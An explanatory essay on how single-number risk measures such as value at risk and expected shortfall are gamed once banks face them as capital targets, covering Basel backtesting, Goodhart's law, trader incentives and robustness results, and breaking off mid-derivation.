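# How single-number risk measures are gamed and give false security once they become targets

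## What a single-number risk measure is and how it becomes a target

A single-number risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible losses or harms into one figure. Banks use such measures to state how much their trading might lose, and regulators use them to set capital requirements, the minimum funding from owners that a bank must have to absorb losses. Other examples include workplace injury rates and the test scores that AI developers cite as evidence of safety. The figure always leaves out most of the range behind it, though a careful reader can allow for that. This becomes a bigger problem when the figure becomes a target, that is, when capital, pay, ranking or permission depends on it. People then have a reason to change the figure, and the easiest way to do so may leave the risk unchanged. Gaming means improving the figure without a matching improvement in what it stands for.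 It can produce false security, meaning confidence that the figure does not justify and the extra risk that people take as a result.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The best-known measure in finance is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Let X be the loss over that period, with losses positive and gains negative, and let p be the confidence level, such as 0.99. The mathematician Ruodu Wang gives the standard formula in a lecture, *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* (2021):

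VaR_p(X) = inf{ x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ p }

In words, VaR is the smallest number x such that the loss stays at or below x with probability at least p. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. It averages VaR over every confidence level from p up to 1:

ES_p(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_q(X) dq, with q running from p to 1

So ES at 97.5% is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

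If a trading desk's one-day 99% VaR is correctly estimated at $10 million, the desk will lose more than $10 million on about 1% of days, or 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more. Suppose two desks both lose exactly $10 million on the days between the 97.5th and 99th percentiles of loss. On the worst 1% of days, the first desk loses $11 million and the second loses $200 million. Both have a 99% VaR of $10 million, but their ES at 97.5% is $10.4 million and $86 million, respectively. The desks differ only in the tail, the rare and extreme outcomes at the end of the distribution, and VaR marks only where that part of the tail begins.

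A bank can't observe the distribution of tomorrow's losses, so it has to estimate it, mostly from past prices. One common method, historical simulation, calculates what today's positions would have lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. The 99% VaR is the loss that only five of those 500 results exceed. Another method assumes a shape for the distribution, often the normal curve, and uses past data to estimate how much each price moves (its volatility) and how far prices move together (their correlation). Under a normal curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss.

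Either way, the result depends on which period of past data the bank uses. A short period may contain only calm markets and give a very low figure, while a figure based on a long period reacts slowly when conditions change. The period is part of what may be called the measurement window, meaning the dates, horizon, probability range and scenarios that a measure takes into account.

### The case for having one number

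Despite all that it omits, VaR appealed to banks because it expresses different kinds of risk in dollars of possible loss. A large bank holds currencies, bonds, shares and options, and its managers can't add a bond's sensitivity to interest rates to an option's sensitivity to volatility. With VaR, they can compare desks, set a limit for each and see when a desk exceeds it. At the end of the 1980s, J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, asked for a daily report on the whole firm's risks. The bank later made the method his staff developed available to other banks.

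An outsider can also hold a bank to a number more easily than to an assurance that its managers are prudent. Even *The costs of accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), an essay critical of the enthusiasm for targets, accepts that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than judgment from personal experience. Similarly, the Basle Committee's bank supervisors admitted in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) that the test they had chosen was statistically weak, but they still preferred a clear, imperfect framework to pure judgment. These are good reasons, and anyone who objects to VaR as a target has to consider what would replace it.

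### How VaR became a target

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets common standards that national supervisors put into force. In 1993 it proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks should hold against market losses. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the Committee agreed, on conditions set out in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank with an approved internal model had to calculate VaR every day at 99% confidence over a ten-day horizon, using at least one year of past data. Its capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

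Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee replied with a list of weaknesses in the models. Real price movements have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves occur more often than under a normal curve. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. VaR typically covers end-of-day positions and misses trading during the day. Models also handle exceptional events badly and rely on simplifications to value complex instruments such as options. Most of the weaknesses that later created openings for gaming are on this list, though the Committee presented them only as limitations of the models.

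Under the rules, a bank with a lower VaR needed less capital. Suppose that a bank's one-day VaR stays at $10 million. Banks could scale a one-day figure up to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives about $31.6 million here. The capital requirement is three times that, or about $95 million, so each dollar cut from the one-day VaR reduces the requirement by about $9.50. Supervisors would welcome some ways of lowering VaR. The Committee let banks count the offsetting effects of different kinds of position partly to encourage them to diversify, and a bank that lowers its VaR by diversifying also lowers its risk if its correlations hold.

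To check the models, the Committee required backtesting, in which the bank compares each day's one-day VaR with the next day's trading result and counts the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the reported VaR. The test uses one-day figures because a trading portfolio changes too much over ten days for the comparison to be meaningful. The number of exceptions over about 250 trading days determines the multiplier.

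| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model produces at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | below 0.1% |

In the yellow zone, the increase applied unless the bank showed that its model was sound. In the red zone, it was almost automatic, and in the worst cases the supervisor could withdraw permission to use the model. The Basle Committee chose three zones because any single threshold low enough to catch most bad models would also flag many good ones. Even with three zones, a model whose "99%" VaR covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of finishing the year in the green zone. If losses follow a normal curve, such a model understates VaR by about an eighth.

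The penalty also comes late. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, describe the resulting choice as a trade: a bank that under-reports saves capital today and accepts some probability of a higher requirement in later quarters. Markets may stay calm, in which case nobody finds out. Even if exceptions do occur, the bank may by then be able to raise capital on better terms. The trade looks most attractive to a bank that is already short of capital. (The Basel rules have since put ES in place of VaR for setting capital, although VaR survives in the backtests.)

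### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than VaR and came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the definition of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

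The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) had already used nearly the same words and presented the law as an inevitable result of accountability.

The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two things, such as money and income, that tends to break down when policy relies on it. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people behave differently under the new policy. Strathern's is about the quality of a single measure and allows no exceptions or degrees. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a measure can get worse under pressure and still be more useful than none. Goodhart's version is easier to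 test for VaR, because one can check whether the relationship between the VaR a bank reports and its later losses weakens when more capital depends on the report.

Neither sentence is a proof. Goodhart describes his own as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more formal argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes. He adds a point missing from the slogan, that authorities that have set a target often want to show it has been met, and so may overlook manipulation when they see it.

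### Four routes of gaming

A trader can make the losses beyond the threshold larger. For example, a contract might earn a small premium on 995 days out of 1,000 and lose $100 million on the other five. Held alone, the contract has a 99% VaR below zero, because a loss occurs on only 0.5% of days. It would add nothing to a requirement based on that figure, and the premium would look like income without risk. Backtesting offers little protection, because the number of exceptions sets the multiplier regardless of their size, although the Basle Committee did tell supervisors to worry more about losses far above VaR.

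A bank can also game a measure that covers positions only at the close of the day or the end of the quarter by cutting its exposure shortly before and restoring it afterwards. This is known as window dressing. The 1996 capital formula was fairly well protected against quarter-end window dressing because it used a sixty-day average, so one low day made little difference. But it did not protect against risk that a desk took on each morning and closed out each afternoon.

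Some exposures fall outside the measure altogether. A model that represents every share by a market index treats a bet on one company as a holding of the whole market. When the Basle Committee asked banks about this in 1995, it found that their models generally did not capture the risk of a default or some other event at a single issuer, and it kept a separate charge for such risks. A desk with a tight VaR limit has a reason to look for risks the model leaves out, because they use up none of the limit.

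The last way to lower VaR is to change the model rather than the portfolio. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank's assumptions about volatility and correlation can move its VaR significantly, and that the bank has wide discretion over them. The period of past data also matters. The Committee's tests suggested that requiring at least one year of data would considerably reduce the differences between the VaR figures that banks reported for the same positions. A bank that wants a lower figure may therefore only need to pick the most favourable of several defensible models.

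### Gaming and honest error

A bank can also report too low a figure by mistake. The Basle Committee listed the innocent explanations for an exception: an overseas office reports its positions wrongly, a program divides by 250 instead of 225, or the model treats some instruments too coarsely. Sometimes the model is sound and the bank was unlucky, or markets moved in a way that past data gave no reason to expect. Much as with gaming, people who rely on the figure believe the bank is safer than it is, and so may lend to it or let it expand.

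The remedy depends on whether the under-reporting is an error or deliberate, since better statistics can fix an error but may only give a determined bank a new model to work around. A run of exceptions during a crisis fits either explanation, so the count alone cannot show intent. Begley and colleagues therefore look at when the exceptions occur. They argue that honest mistakes should not cluster in the quarters after a bank's own capital has fallen, whereas deliberate under-reporting should, because that is when the bank gains most from it. They acknowledge the objection that a crisis might damage a bank's capital and its model at the same time. An absence of exceptions is no easier to interpret, because a desk whose losses are very rare and very large can pass its backtest for years.

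## Theory: what a trader does under a value-at-risk limit

Suppose a trader can take a bet that gains $1 million with probability 99.2% and loses $100 million with probability 0.8%. Its average gain is $0.192 million (0.992 × $1 million − 0.008 × $100 million). Its 99% VaR is minus $1 million, meaning a gain, because the loss has a probability below 1%. A desk with a VaR limit of $5 million may therefore take the bet, even ten times over. Ten copies that all win or lose together have a VaR of minus $10 million, though they lose $1 billion with probability 0.8%. Each extra copy improves the reported figure. Selling insurance against a rare disaster has roughly this pattern of returns, as did the top-rated mortgage securities UBS held before the 2008 crisis.

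Now suppose the trader takes two such bets, independent of each other. The chance that at least one loses is 1 − 0.992², or 1.59%, which is above 1%. If one loses and the other wins, the net loss is $99 million, so the VaR rises to $99 million. Yet most people would prefer the two independent bets to two copies of one bet, because the average gain is the same and the chance of losing $200 million is far smaller.

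| Position | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | Worst outcome | Chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 0.8% | gain of $1 million | loss of $100 million | 0.8% |
| Two copies of one bet | 0.8% | gain of $2 million | loss of $200 million | 0.8% |
| Two independent bets | 1.59% | loss of $99 million | loss of $200 million | 0.0064% |
| Ten copies of one bet | 0.8% | gain of $10 million | loss of $1 billion | 0.8% |
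| Ten independent bets | 7.7% | loss of $91 million | loss of $1 billion | below one in a trillion |

In this case a VaR limit favours concentration over diversification. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) gives a similar example by Marco Avellaneda. An investor can buy 100 different bonds, each with a face value of $100, or put the whole $10,000 into one of them. Each bond has a 1% chance of defaulting and losing the investor $100; otherwise it pays $2. At 95% confidence, the diversified portfolio has a VaR of $106 (three defaults, less the payments on the other 97 bonds). The concentrated portfolio shows a gain of $200, even though the investor has a 1% chance of losing the whole $10,000.

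A risk measure is subadditive if the figure for a combined position never exceeds the sum of the figures for its parts. VaR is not subadditive, so a bank's VaR can exceed the sum of its desks' limits even when every desk stays within its own. For example, ten desks with one independent bet each can all report no VaR loss while the bank as a whole has a VaR of $91 million.

It is less clear how often real portfolios behave like this. Daníelsson cites work showing that VaR and expected shortfall rank risky projects in the same order far enough out in the tail, but he leaves open whether 99% is far enough. It isn't for the bet above, but 99.5% would be, because the VaR of a single bet would then be $100 million. A trader could respond by looking for a bet that loses $200 million with probability 0.4%. *Proper conditioning for coherent VaR in portfolio management* (2007) argues that where fat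 tails cause the problem, calculating VaR from the right information about current conditions may restore the case for using it to control separate traders. Better information can't help when the probability of loss really is 0.8% and everybody already knows it.

### An investor who obeys the limit exactly

Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) models an investor who dislikes risk, can hold only shares and a safe bond, knows the true odds and obeys the limit. The investor starts with wealth W₀, trades continuously until a fixed date T, and cares only about wealth on that date. The limit sets a floor F and a small probability α, and wealth at T may fall below F with probability at most α. With α = 1%, the investor's 99% VaR can therefore be at most W₀ − F. If α were 100%, there would be no limit, and if it were zero, the investor would have to insure the whole portfolio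 against ending below the floor.

By trading shares and bonds, this investor can arrange almost any pattern of wealth across the possible states of the world at T. The problem then resembles shopping. Each state has a price, which is what the investor pays today for a dollar that arrives only in that state. A dollar in a crash costs more than a dollar in an equally probable boom, because most people are poorer in a crash and want the dollar more. Basak and Shapiro divide each state's price by its probability and call the result the state price density, ξ. Good states have a low ξ and bad states have a high one. With today's ξ set at 1, the investor's problem is:

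maximise E[u(W_T)]

subject to E[ξ × W_T] ≤ W₀ and P(W_T ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

Here u is the investor's satisfaction with a given amount of wealth, and it rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, which is how economists represent a dislike of risk. The first constraint is the budget. The second is the VaR limit. The best plan has three parts:

- W_T = I(yξ) in the good states, where ξ is below a lower threshold
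- W_T = F in the middling states, between the lower and upper thresholds
- W_T = I(yξ) in the worst states, where ξ is at or above the upper threshold

The function I gives the amount of wealth at which one more dollar is worth exactly its price to the investor, and the number y is set so that the plan uses up the budget. In good states the investor follows the same rule as someone without a limit. In middling states the investor buys enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor, and in the worst states buys none. Because the limit restricts only how often wealth ends below the floor, the investor can comply by insuring all but 1% of the probability, and it makes sense to leave out the 1% that costs most to insure.

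In Basak and Shapiro's main numerical example, the floor is 90% of starting wealth, α = 1% and the horizon is one year, so an investor who starts with $100 million has a floor of $90 million. Their parameters imply that the good states have a probability of about 62%, the middling states 37% and the worst states 1%. A dollar payable only in the worst states costs about 2.5 cents today, two and a half times its expected payout. Without a limit, the investor would borrow to hold shares worth 160% of their wealth and would finish below $90 million about 28% of the time, compared with 1% under the limit.

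So the limit greatly reduces the measured risk. But the insurance costs money and the investor's budget is no larger, so wealth has to be lower in every uninsured state, including the worst ones. At the edge of the worst 1% of states, an investor without a limit has about $45 million left and one with the limit has about $40 million. In a state that is only slightly better, the investor with the limit has $90 million. That investor never finishes with an amount between $40 million and $90 million.

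Basak and Shapiro prove, for a standard family of utility functions and steady market conditions, that expected extreme losses are at least as large with a VaR limit as without one. Across the settings they tabulate, the limit makes losses in the worst states only 1% to 10% larger. Their article also reports losses two to ten times as large, but those ratios compare a VaR limit with a limit on expected losses rather than with no limit.

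The limit also changes how the investor trades during the year. When markets start to fall, the investor sells shares to protect the floor. If the fall continues towards the uninsured states, the investor buys shares again, and may put a larger fraction of wealth into them than an investor without a limit would. Suppose ξ reaches 2.2 halfway through the year, close to the upper threshold of 2.23. The investor has about $60 million left and will probably end up either at $90 million or below $40 million. To keep a good chance of reaching $90 million, the investor holds about 1.4 times the usual fraction of wealth in shares. If the gamble fails, the loss is among the 1% of outcomes that the limit ignores. If prices fall much further before the year ends, recovery becomes too unlikely to justify the extra shares, and the investor returns to the usual fraction. This extra exposure is rare, and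 with these parameters it arises at mid-year in fewer than 1% of cases.

In this model, the limit makes the worst losses larger even though no one cheats or picks a convenient estimate. The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that the investor can always trade and that prices never jump. The shortest horizon in the paper's table is three months, but the Basel rules used ten days. The model also assumes that the investor bears every loss, whereas a bank's shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, which gives them an additional reason to neglect the worst states.

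### Meeting a limit with options

Basak and Shapiro point out that their investor is in the same position as someone who insures the whole portfolio and then sells back the cover for the worst states. A bank could do something similar with traded put options, which pay their holder when a price falls below an agreed level. In Daníelsson's account, a bank that wants a lower VaR buys puts that protect it against losses just above the VaR it would like to report, and sells puts that begin to pay out just beyond its present VaR.

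Suppose the bank's 99% VaR is $20 million and it wants to report $10 million. It buys puts that refund any loss above $10 million and pays for them by selling puts that cost it money once the loss passes $20 million. Losses above $20 million are rarer, so the puts it sells are cheaper than the puts it buys, and it has to sell more of them. Say the premiums balance when it sells three puts for every one it buys. A loss that would have been $20 million is now $10 million, so the 99% VaR falls to $10 million. But a loss that would have been $40 million becomes $70 million, because the bank receives $30 million on the puts it bought and pays out $60 million on those it sold.

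Daníelsson's conclusion depends on the bank selling more puts than it buys, but he doesn't discuss the three-to-one ratio in his example. (His text also has the bank selling a call, apparently a slip for a put.) If the bank sold only as many puts as it bought, every loss above $20 million would shrink by $10 million, less the cost of the options, and the trade would be an ordinary partial hedge. With more puts sold than bought, the bank does what Daníelsson says: it increases its downside risk in order to report less of it. He adds that the trade lowers expected profit and that the bank is within its rights, because the rule controls only one point of the distribution. The damage could also be far greater than the 1% to 10% in Basak and Shapiro's table, because it grows with the number of puts the bank sells, and a VaR limit alone doesn't restrict that number.

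### A limit that is recalculated

Basak and Shapiro's limit applies to a plan the investor makes at the start of the year, and no one checks the plan again until the end. For the investor who is down to $60 million at mid-year, the chance of finishing below the floor has risen from 1% to about 39%. A risk manager who recalculated that chance then would tell the investor to sell, which would prevent the gamble.

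Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, formalize this objection. They describe the earlier models as either static or dynamically inconsistent, and note that firms commonly re-evaluate VaR with the latest information as they trade. When the model includes this re-evaluation, the perverse result disappears. A trader with a VaR limit always takes less risk than a trader without one, and extreme losses become less likely.

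This is a strong reply, since the 1996 Basel rules already required banks to calculate VaR every day. Basak and Shapiro had partly anticipated it. They report, without giving details, that the best plan has the same structure when the constraint applies repeatedly. Both claims can be true, because a limit that is renewed each year still leaves the investor free within the year. The result seems to depend on how much a trader can do between calculations, which may be a great deal for a desk that trades heavily within the day.

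Recalculating VaR often doesn't help with the bet at the start of this section, because its VaR remains a gain of $1 million until the day of the loss. Cuoco and colleagues also find that a limit on the average loss in the tail can be converted into an equivalent VaR limit, which suggests that in their model a portfolio's VaR and the size of its worst losses rise and fall together. This isn't true of the bet, which has a 97.5% expected shortfall of $31.3 million even though its VaR is a gain. The theory therefore gives little reason to worry about a desk that trades ordinary shares under a VaR limit and recalculates its VaR often. The more serious danger comes from instruments whose losses are rare and very large.

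Price jumps also weaken Basak and Shapiro's result, though less clearly. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013), an unfinished draft, keeps the one-off limit but lets share prices fall suddenly and lets the investor trade options. Because investors pay a premium to avoid jumps, a dollar paid out in the worst states becomes more expensive. The upper threshold rises from 2.23 to 3.51 or 5.98, depending on the size of the premium. The investor moves closer to full insurance and, in more of the bad states, is better off than an investor without a limit.

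The draft presents this as easing the problem, but it remains beyond the threshold, and the draft's figures imply that it gets worse. The limited investor's wealth in those states drops from about 89% of the unlimited investor's to 82% and then 75%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an investor who overlooks jumps will leave too many states uninsured and so unknowingly break the limit.

In all these models, the investor dislikes risk and so has some reason to be careful even in the states that the limit ignores. A trader who shares in profits but not in losses may have no such reason. *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes research by John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo, who find that VaR and expected shortfall limits fail to restrain traders who seek risk.

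Even without a VaR limit, people may gamble after losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments that people tend to avoid risk when they are ahead of some reference point and to seek it when they are behind. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), calculate that an investor with such preferences would trade much like Basak and Shapiro's investor. This makes the theory hard to test on individual traders, because someone who takes more risk after a bad month may be responding to the VaR limit or may have done the same without it.

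### Many firms under the same limit

So far, we have considered a single investor too small to affect prices. The states that Basak and Shapiro's investor leaves uninsured depend only on α and the distribution of state prices, not on the investor's wealth or tastes. If many firms had the same 99% limit over the same period, they would all leave the same 1% of states uninsured, and their largest losses would come at the same time.

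To study the effect on prices, Basak and Shapiro place one investor with a VaR limit and one without in the same economy, and let share prices adjust until the two hold all the shares. Compared with an economy without limits, the market is less volatile when it is rising and more volatile when it is falling. The extra volatility appears when the limited investor starts to buy heavily, hoping to finish at the floor. In this model the reward for each unit of risk is constant, so volatility must rise to make shares less attractive and bring demand into line with supply. Basak and Shapiro suggest this may help explain the turbulence and large losses of August 1998, but they have no data on what banks and funds held at the time.

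Berkelaar and colleagues alter the set-up and get a milder result. In their economy, the VaR period and the investors' planning period end on the same date, which removes an artificial jump in prices that the original model produces when the limit expires. With half of the investors under the limit, volatility is usually lower than without limits, and market falls of up to 25% become less likely. Falls of more than 25% become more likely if the limit is loose, with α at 5%. A very tight floor, at 99% of starting wealth, makes falls of more than 30% more likely. Large falls also become more likely when investors consume a large part of their wealth, because they have more trouble meeting the limit after a loss. Both models use a one-off limit, however, so the objection by Cuoco and colleagues applies to both.

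Frequent recalculation creates a different problem when many firms do it. A trader who obeys a recalculated limit has to sell when measured risk rises. One trader can sell without disturbing the market, but if many sell at once, prices fall, measured risk rises again and traders have to sell more. Daníelsson (2003), in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, calls risk endogenous when it arises in this way from people's own responses to it. He also developed this argument with the economist Hyun Song Shin.

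He contrasts financial risk with the weather. Taking an umbrella because rain is forecast does not change the chance of rain, but selling shares because markets are reported to be riskier does change the market. In calm periods some people buy while others sell, and a bank can treat risk like the weather without much harm. In a crisis most people want to sell, so a model based on calm periods is a poor guide.

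Daníelsson's examples include the stock market crash of October 1987, in which VaR limits played no part. Many American investors were using portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell. It covered $60 billion to $90 billion, or only about 3% of the market. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, the market fell by 10%. Under the strategy, investors should have sold $12 billion over those days, but they managed to sell only $4 billion, which left a large backlog for Monday, the day of the crash. Daníelsson acknowledges that economists still disagree about the causes.

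VaR was in wide use by the Russian crisis of 1998. According to Daníelsson, the volatility of some assets more than doubled, many firms breached their limits, and they moved out of risky assets together. He proposes a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." A few crises are weak evidence for such a general rule, and the 1987 example shows that the same spiral can start without regulation.

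With Jean-Pierre Zigrand, Daníelsson also built a model in which firms with different attitudes to risk trade under VaR-type limits. Unlike Basak and Shapiro's investor, these firms do harm by cutting their risk. Daníelsson reports that strict enough limits can reduce or even eliminate the danger that excessive risk-taking will bring down the whole system, but they also lower share prices and liquidity and raise volatility. Unrelated assets begin to move together, because a firm that reaches its limit scales down all its risky holdings. Under tight limits there may be no price at which all the sellers find buyers, unless the regulator exempts some institutions. The model can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harms for the banks that the Basel rules covered.

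Others doubted that banks behaved uniformly enough for this to matter. Daníelsson quotes Roger Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that its examiners saw banks calculating VaR in very different ways. Ferguson added that banks also differed in their customers and their appetite for risk, and that risk models were unlikely ever to be the main influence on what they did. The finance scholar Philippe Jorion saw no evidence that VaR systems destabilised the financial system, and complained that the critics had no plausible alternative.

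Some data also supported the sceptics. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the daily trading revenues of six American banks from January 1998 to March 2000 and found an average correlation of only 12%, so on most days the banks were not winning and losing together. Daníelsson answers that we can learn little about a crisis from an average. Correlations between national stock markets do change a great deal in bad times. In one study he cites in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, the correlation between American and German shares was 8.6% in months when both markets rose and 52% in months when both fell. The banks' average correlation over 27 months could easily be low even if all six lost money at once for a few weeks in 1998.

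## Theory: whether a different risk measure resists gaming

A trader can take the bet from the last section, with its 0.8% chance of losing $100 million and its $1 million gain otherwise, under almost any VaR limit. An expected shortfall (ES) limit is harder to get around. The worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of the 0.8% in which the bet loses $100 million and another 1.7% in which it gains $1 million. The 97.5% ES is the average loss over these outcomes, (0.8 × $100 million − 1.7 × $1 million) / 2.5, or $31.3 million, so a desk with an ES limit of $5 million could not take the bet.

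If the loss is ten times larger and ten times rarer, the trader loses $1 billion with probability 0.08%. The ES is then (0.08 × $1,000 million − 2.42 × $1 million) / 2.5, or $31.0 million, slightly less than before. ES depends on the size of a rare loss multiplied by its probability, so an ES limit doesn't cap the loss itself. If the loss is rare enough, ES can be a gain.

| Position (each bet gains $1 million if it does not lose) | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | Worst outcome |
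|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% chance of losing $100 million | gain of $1 million | loss of $31.3 million | loss of $100 million |
| Ten copies of that bet | gain of $10 million | loss of $313 million | loss of $1 billion |
| Ten independent bets of that kind | loss of $91 million | loss of $102 million | loss of $1 billion |
| 0.08% chance of losing $1 billion | gain of $1 million | loss of $31.0 million | loss of $1 billion |
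| 0.02% chance of losing $100 million | gain of $1 million | gain of $0.2 million | loss of $100 million |
| 1,000 copies of the 0.02% bet | gain of $1 billion | gain of $192 million | loss of $100 billion |

ES corrects one fault of VaR. Ten independent bets have a much lower ES than ten copies of one bet, so an ES limit does not favour concentration as a VaR limit can. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed conditions that a "coherent" risk measure must meet. An empty position must have zero risk, and a position that does worse in every outcome must have a higher figure. Adding $1 million of cash must lower the figure by $1 million, and doubling a position must double the figure (positive homogeneity). Lastly, the figure for a combined position must be no higher than the sum of the figures for its parts (subadditivity). VaR fails only the last condition and ES meets them all, which is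 partly why the Basel Committee endorsed it.

But positive homogeneity also causes the problem in the table's last row. If one copy of a bet has an ES below zero, a thousand copies have an ES a thousand times further below zero. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen and Munari, 2024) proposes testing whether a large enough multiple of any position that can lose money has positive risk. VaR generally fails this test and, more surprisingly, so does ES.

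### When the model is wrong

The figures above assume that everybody knows the odds. A bank has only a model, and it chooses its positions with that model. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, study what happens when the model is slightly wrong. Let X be the loss according to the model and Z the true loss. The bank picks a rule g, which says how much of each possible loss it will bear, so as to make ρ(g(X)) as small as possible. Here ρ is the risk measure, such as VaR or ES. If g_X is the best rule under the model, the quantity that matters to a regulator is the solvency gap:

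solvency gap = ρ(g_X(Z)) − ρ(g_X(X))

The first term is the position's actual risk, and the second is the risk the bank perceives and reports. Comparing the position with the one the bank would have chosen if it had known Z would not help, because nobody knows Z when the bank sets its capital.

Embrechts and colleagues call a risk measure robust against optimisation at X if, for at least one best rule g_X, the function ρ(g_X(Y)) is continuous at Y = X. In other words, the solvency gap must shrink to zero as the truth approaches the model. They apply the definition to this problem:

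minimise ρ(g(X))

subject to v ≤ g ≤ w and E[γ(X) × g(X)] ≥ x₀

The functions v and w set the smallest and largest loss the bank may bear in each state. The function γ is a state price divided by a probability, like ξ in Basak and Shapiro's model. The last constraint is the budget. Insurance costs money, so the bank has to keep losses worth at least x₀ at market prices.

VaR fails the test whenever X has a positive density over its whole range, γ is bounded and the bounds on g leave the bank a real choice. Every best rule for VaR jumps exactly at the threshold, where the bank goes from bearing a small loss to bearing a large one. ES passes if prices and bounds vary continuously (apart from isolated breaks), the bounds do not grow too fast and the losses are not too fat-tailed. Some models of operational risk violate the last condition because the average loss is infinite, and minimising ES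 from past data may then be as bad as minimising VaR.

In one simulation, a bank buys insurance to minimise either its 99% VaR or its 97.5% ES. The underlying loss follows an exponential distribution, whose single parameter the bank estimates at 1. When it minimises VaR, the bank limits its loss to 0.772 unless the underlying loss exceeds 4.605, which it estimates will happen 1% of the time. It buys no insurance against losses above 4.605, and its reported VaR is 0.772. If the true parameter is 0.999, losses above 4.605 occur 1.005% of the time, so the 99th percentile falls in the uninsured part and the actual VaR is 4.61, the same as with no insurance. An error of 0.1% in the parameter has made the VaR about six times the reported figure.

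The best rule for ES has a similar shape to the one for VaR, but the bank goes without insurance only for losses above about 27, which have a probability of about one in a trillion under the model. The actual ES stays within about 0.5% of the reported figure (roughly 1.15) as long as the true parameter is within 50% of the estimate. Without insurance, ES would be 4.69. Embrechts and colleagues also let the bank estimate the parameter from samples of increasing size, with 10,000 repetitions for each size. The average squared gap between the actual and reported figures shrank with more data under ES but not under VaR.

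This conclusion reverses an older one. Statisticians usually call a measure robust if a few strange data points barely change it, and on that criterion VaR is better. *Statistical robustness and time consistency* makes the point with a general argument: 

a tiny probability of a large enough loss can move an average, and ES with it, by any amount. The full paper, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), extends this to coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses. For example, if a bank calculates ES from 500 past days, it averages the worst 12.5 of them, so a single mistaken entry of $100 million adds up to $8 million.

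Embrechts and colleagues reply that such comparisons apply VaR and ES to the same position. In practice, a bank knows which measure the regulator has chosen before it picks its positions, and it will pick different positions under each measure. Their argument seems right for a measure used as a target, but the older criterion still matters for one that a bank uses only for its own information.

They acknowledge that their criterion is a minimum. It requires the gap to vanish as the model approaches the truth, but sets no rate, so a small error could still do great damage under ES. A bank might protect itself by minimising the worst figure across several models. In one special case this makes VaR pass the test, though the best rule still has a jump, a little further out. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) applies a similar method to insurers, whose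 models can give very different estimates of the largest losses. The resulting figure is at least as high as under any one of the models, so adding a model that gives a lower figure can't reduce it, although leaving out one that gives a higher figure can.

### When the trader's own losses are limited

So far the bank has wanted a low ES and has failed only because of its model. A trader, however, may want higher pay and see the ES limit as an obstacle. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, give the trader an "S-shaped" utility function, which means the trader avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses. They point out that this can be rational, because a trader who loses $10 billion of the bank's money loses the same job and reputation as one who loses $1 billion.

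Their main theorem requires two assumptions. The first is that the trader's distress grows no faster than the loss raised to some power below one. The second is that the market is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs, and that the price of a dollar in the worst states, divided by its probability, has no upper bound. Under these assumptions, an ES limit does not lower the highest expected utility the trader can approach. A VaR limit at the same confidence level is weaker still, because VaR never exceeds ES.

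The proof uses a payoff with only two levels. The trader gains G with probability 1 − α and loses D with a small probability α. For a 97.5% ES limit of L, the loss that exactly uses up the limit is:

D = [0.025 × L + (0.025 − α) × G] / α

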